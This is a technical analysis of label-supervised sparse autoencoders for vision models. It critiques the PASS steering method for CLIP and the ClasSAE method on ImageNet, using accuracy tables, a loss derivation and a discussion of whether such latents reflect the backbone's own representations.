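Chatzoudis and colleagues added a label term to the SAEs they used for steering CLIP. For a training image i with latent values zᵢ, their method PASS (Prototype-Aligned Sparse Steering) minimises

reconstruction loss + w‖zᵢ − z̄‖²,

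where z̄ is the average of the latent values over the image's class and w is 0.8. The labels are needed only during training. At test time the SAE steers each image as in VS2, by amplifying every active latent.

The table compares the accuracy of VS2 with and without this training, in percent:

| Dataset | Model | VS2 | VS2 with PASS | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | ViT-B/32 | 64.52 | 70.64 | +6.12 |
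| CIFAR-100 | ViT-B/16 | 68.08 | 68.23 | +0.15 |
| CUB-200 | ViT-B/32 | 52.69 | 52.97 | +0.28 |
| CUB-200 | ViT-B/16 | 56.14 | 56.63 | +0.49 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | ViT-B/32 | 58.14 | 57.94 | −0.20 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | ViT-B/16 | 62.92 | 62.98 | +0.06 |

Only one of the six changes is large. On CUB-200, the improvements are 16 and 28 of the 5,794 test photographs, so PASS did little or nothing for bird species. The first version of the paper presented PASS in its main text and conclusion, but the latest version moves it to an appendix and omits it from the abstract and main results. Both versions state that PASS outperforms VS2 on all datasets, but ViT-B/32 did worse with PASS than with VS2 on Tiny-ImageNet.

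Labels can improve bird classification much more than PASS does. Gong and colleagues found that an ordinary linear probe on CLIP's larger ViT-L/14 beat zero-shot classification by 22 points on CUB-200. PASS, which also needs a label for every training image, beat zero-shot classification by 1.21 and 1.57 points with the two smaller models.

The form of the added term may explain the weak result. It pulls images of the same class together, which reduces the within-class variance in Fisher's ratio, but it does not increase the distance between the class means. The term would not penalize two gull species for having identical latent values. Chatzoudis and colleagues suggest that classes with many shared features may need several prototypes each, but more prototypes would not push two species apart either.

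The term also has a modest effect on how much each latent is worth. Suppose the decoder directions have length 1 and are at right angles. If a feature deviates from its class average by u and its latent deviates by v, the loss is (u − v)² + wv², which is smallest at v = u/(1 + w). With w = 0.8, the latent keeps 56% of any variation within a class. The background texture varies within every class, so its latent is worth 0.56 instead of 1.0. A mark that every member of one species has doesn't vary within a class, so its latent is worth as much as before. The texture is then worth about 450 times as much as the mark, down from about 800 times.

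Chatzoudis and colleagues also varied the weight w on CIFAR-100:

| Weight w | FVU | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.344 | 68.80% |
| 0.5 | 0.489 | 70.40% |
| 1.0 | 0.539 | 70.61% |
| 2.0 | 0.570 | 70.76% |

These results are labelled ViT-B/16, but the accuracies fit those of ViT-B/32 at w = 0.8 much better. Accuracy rises as the reconstruction gets worse, and VS2's steering formula, which adds α(x̂ − b) to the original activation, suggests why. As w grows, x̂ moves towards the average reconstruction of the class the encoder associates with the image, so the edit moves the activation towards that class. The SAE has become a rough classifier, but it may have done so by shrinking the latents that vary within classes, without learning any new feature. A linear probe on the latents of both SAEs would help to check this, because a probe can undo shrinkage but cannot restore a missing feature.

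### How ClasSAE assigns latents to classes

*ClasSAE* (Stępień, Mazur and colleagues, 2026) uses labels to influence which latents are active, while also learning which latents belong to which classes. The paper describes an earlier method, SAEmnesia, which first trains an SAE without labels and then collapses each class onto a single latent. ClasSAE needs only one training run and lets classes share latents, so one latent for striped fur could serve both tigers and zebras.

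A feature-class affinity matrix M stores the assignments, with a row for each latent and a column for each class. An entry near 1 means that the latent belongs to the class, and an entry near 0 means that it doesn't. The entries must sum to a fixed budget, because otherwise every latent could belong to every class. In the ImageNet experiments, with 16,384 latents and 1,000 classes, the budget is 40 times the number of latents, or 655,360. Training also determines how to divide this budget among the latents, so a general latent can have a budget of dozens of classes and a specialised one about one.

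Choosing a latent's classes with an ordinary top-k rule would block learning, because a small change in the scores usually leaves the chosen set as it was and so produces no gradient. ClasSAE uses a soft version. Given scores v₁, v₂, … and a budget, it gives each item the weight

ψ((vⱼ − t)/α),

where ψ is a smooth function that rises from 0 to 1, α controls how sharp the rise is, and t is the threshold at which the weights add up to the budget. Applied to a row of learned scores, this produces the latent's row of M. Applied to the latent values for an image, with the number of active latents k̂ as the budget, it produces selection weights pᵢ that are close to 1 for the active latents and close to 0 for the others.

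The score of class c for an image is then

s_c = (p₁M₁c + p₂M₂c + …) ÷ k̂,

which is roughly the share of the image's active latents that belong to class c. If a photograph of a herring gull activates 380 latents, of which 300 belong to herring gulls and 280 to western gulls, the scores are 0.79 and 0.74. The agreement loss is low when the true class scores higher than the rest. Training adds it, with a weight of 0.2, to the reconstruction error and a term that discourages dead latents. Its gradients change both the matrix and the encoder.

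The score depends on which latents are active, not on how strongly they fire. Stępień and colleagues explain that reconstruction largely determines the latent values, so a single large value could otherwise dominate the score. The agreement loss therefore leaves out the factor a² from the earlier calculation, and a faint mark counts as much as a strong background if its latent is active. The score is highest when all the active latents belong to the image's class, however few they are, so an image doesn't need to activate every latent of its class.

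The loss is less well suited to separating close rivals. It uses a softmax to turn the scores into probabilities, making each class's probability proportional to e raised to its score. Since scores lie between 0 and 1, even a perfect score gives the true class a probability of only about 0.3% among 1,000 classes. Training therefore continues to adjust for images that are already classified correctly. It also pushes the closest rival's score down at most 2.7 times as hard as the score of a class with nothing in common with the image. For an image of another gull species, for example, the push on the western gull score is at most 2.7 times the push on the tractor score. Dividing the scores by a small constant before the softmax would put more weight on close rivals.

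Rare latents may also be at a disadvantage. For a fixed encoder and a simpler version of the loss, Stępień and colleagues prove that the best matrix assigns its entries to the latents that are active most often in a class. A latent that is active on only a few images of each class would not be assigned to any class. They report not seeing this in practice but are unsure why.

### ClasSAE on ImageNet

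Stępień and colleagues trained ClasSAE and six ordinary designs on CLIP ViT-L/14's vectors for ImageNet. Most had about 380 active latents per image. Two of the three ClasSAE versions, soft and hard, use BatchTopK and differ in how gradients reach the encoder. The third uses an L1 penalty.

To classify without a separate classifier, they picked the class with the highest s_c. For the ordinary SAEs, they built a matrix after training, based on how much more often each latent is active in a class than overall. They also ran targeted probe perturbation, which removes the latents most closely tied to one class and measures how much more accuracy the probe for that class loses than the probes for other classes. Each probe classifies equal numbers of positive and negative images, so chance accuracy is 50%, and the score would be 0.5 if one probe fell from perfect accuracy to chance while the others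 were unaffected.

| SAE | Explained variance | Accuracy | Perturbation, 20 latents | 200 latents | 600 latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 penalty | 0.899 | 76.0% | 0.428 | 0.465 | 0.432 |
| TopK | 0.970 | 61.1% | 0.423 | 0.304 | 0.067 |
| BatchTopK | 0.973 | 0.2% | 0.450 | 0.266 | 0.051 |
| JumpReLU | 0.986 | 67.8% | 0.102 | 0.463 | 0.281 |
| ClasSAE, soft | 0.934 | 75.0% | 0.082 | 0.471 | 0.513 |
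| ClasSAE, hard | 0.910 | 78.9% | 0.064 | 0.479 | 0.517 |
| ClasSAE, L1 | 0.864 | 79.9% | 0.011 | 0.394 | 0.474 |
| ClasSAE, shuffled labels | 0.977 | 0.1% | 0.453 | 0.272 | 0.052 |

Using the labels made reconstruction worse. Soft ClasSAE leaves 6.6% of the variance unexplained and the hard version 9.0%, compared with 2.7% for BatchTopK. With shuffled labels, the same method leaves only 2.3% unexplained, so the worse reconstruction comes from fitting the real classes and not from the method's added components.

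The gain in classification is smaller than it appears from most of the table. BatchTopK's accuracy was 0.2%, but its latents almost certainly contain information about the classes, since removing 20 of them disables most of a class's probe. The matrix built after training is evidently a poor way to read those latents. It works well for the plain L1 design, which reached 76.0%, more than soft ClasSAE and only 3.9 points less than the best version. A fairer test would train a logistic regression on the latents of every SAE, and another on CLIP's own vectors.

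The L1 design reconstructs poorly but classifies well, which Stępień and colleagues take as evidence of a trade-off between reconstruction and class separation. Across the three versions of ClasSAE, accuracy does rise as explained variance falls. But the ordinary designs don't fit this pattern, because JumpReLU has the best reconstruction among them and the second-best accuracy.

On targeted probe perturbation, the ranking depends on how many latents the experimenter removes. ClasSAE is clearly ahead when 600 are removed but far behind when 20 are, probably because an average class has about 655 latents and removing 20 leaves most of the evidence in place. When each design is scored at the best of the three removal counts for it, hard ClasSAE scores 0.517, the L1 design 0.465 and BatchTopK 0.450. BatchTopK reaches its score with only 20 latents removed. ClasSAE may thus bring in features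 that an ordinary SAE would neglect, but it spreads each class over more latents, which makes the SAE harder to use for anyone who wants to inspect only a few.

ClasSAE took about an hour to train, compared with less than ten minutes for the other designs, and its soft top-k step limits how far it can scale. The experiments also don't show whether it helps with fine-grained classes in particular. A first check could compare the accuracy gain on ImageNet's dog breeds with the gain on classes that are not easily confused with others.

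### Fitting the task or describing the backbone

A dictionary trained with labels may be worse for any question the labels don't cover. With PASS, this is clearest when the labels are coarser than the eventual task. If the only labels are "gull" and "tern", the mark that separates two species of gull varies within a class, and PASS shrinks it just as it shrinks the background. If the same SAE were later used to identify species, its reconstruction-task gap would be larger than if it had been trained without labels. ClasSAE is safer here because a latent for one species can belong to the class "gull" without lowering any gull's score. But neither method's label term rewards a feature unrelated to the classes, and when the number of active latents is limited, features that improve that term can displace it. An unexpected property of the photographs, such as a watermark equally common across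 species, would be easier to miss.

Using labels to train an SAE also makes it less clear whether its latents reflect how the backbone works. A linear probe can find a direction that separates two species even if the backbone doesn't use that direction, and a label term can lead an SAE's encoder to do the same. The latent would then reflect the researchers' task instead of the backbone's workings. The shuffled labels partly address this worry, because ClasSAE could not classify new images after training on them, so the class information must have been present in CLIP's vectors. But the latents may still not match the units in which CLIP represents that information.

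Stępień and colleagues offer a little evidence that the latents are more than copies of the labels. They trained ClasSAE on image-patch activations from another vision model, DINOv3, and gave every patch the label of the whole image. In a picture of a Siamese cat beside a terrier, the latents assigned to each animal's class were active on that animal. However, this is a single picture, and a good patch classifier might behave the same way.

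Stępień and colleagues measured the effect of their edits on classifiers they had trained themselves, which shows that the latents separate the classes but not that CLIP depends on them. A stronger test would remove a latent and measure the effect on the backbone's own predictions (for CLIP, its zero-shot predictions), with the controls that Sharma used for aircraft. Mechanistic CBM avoids part of the problem by training its SAE without labels and training a separate layer to predict the concepts.

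Stępień and colleagues point out that many uses of SAEs require labels anyway. Someone who wants to make a model forget a class, or to reduce a known bias, has already decided which class or attribute matters and needs labelled examples to find the relevant latents. Using the same labels in training then adds little work. When the researchers removed one class from ImageNet vectors, a classifier's accuracy on the other classes fell by 1.1 points with hard ClasSAE, 3.4 with JumpReLU and 5.5 with the L1 design.

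The defence is convincing for edits to labelled classes, where the edit needs to work and change nothing else. It doesn't extend to the search for unknown concepts that Peng and colleagues recommend, because nobody can supply labels for those concepts. A researcher who needs both could train an ordinary SAE for exploration and one trained with labels for editing, or apply the label term to only part of a dictionary and train the remaining latents only to reconstruct activations.
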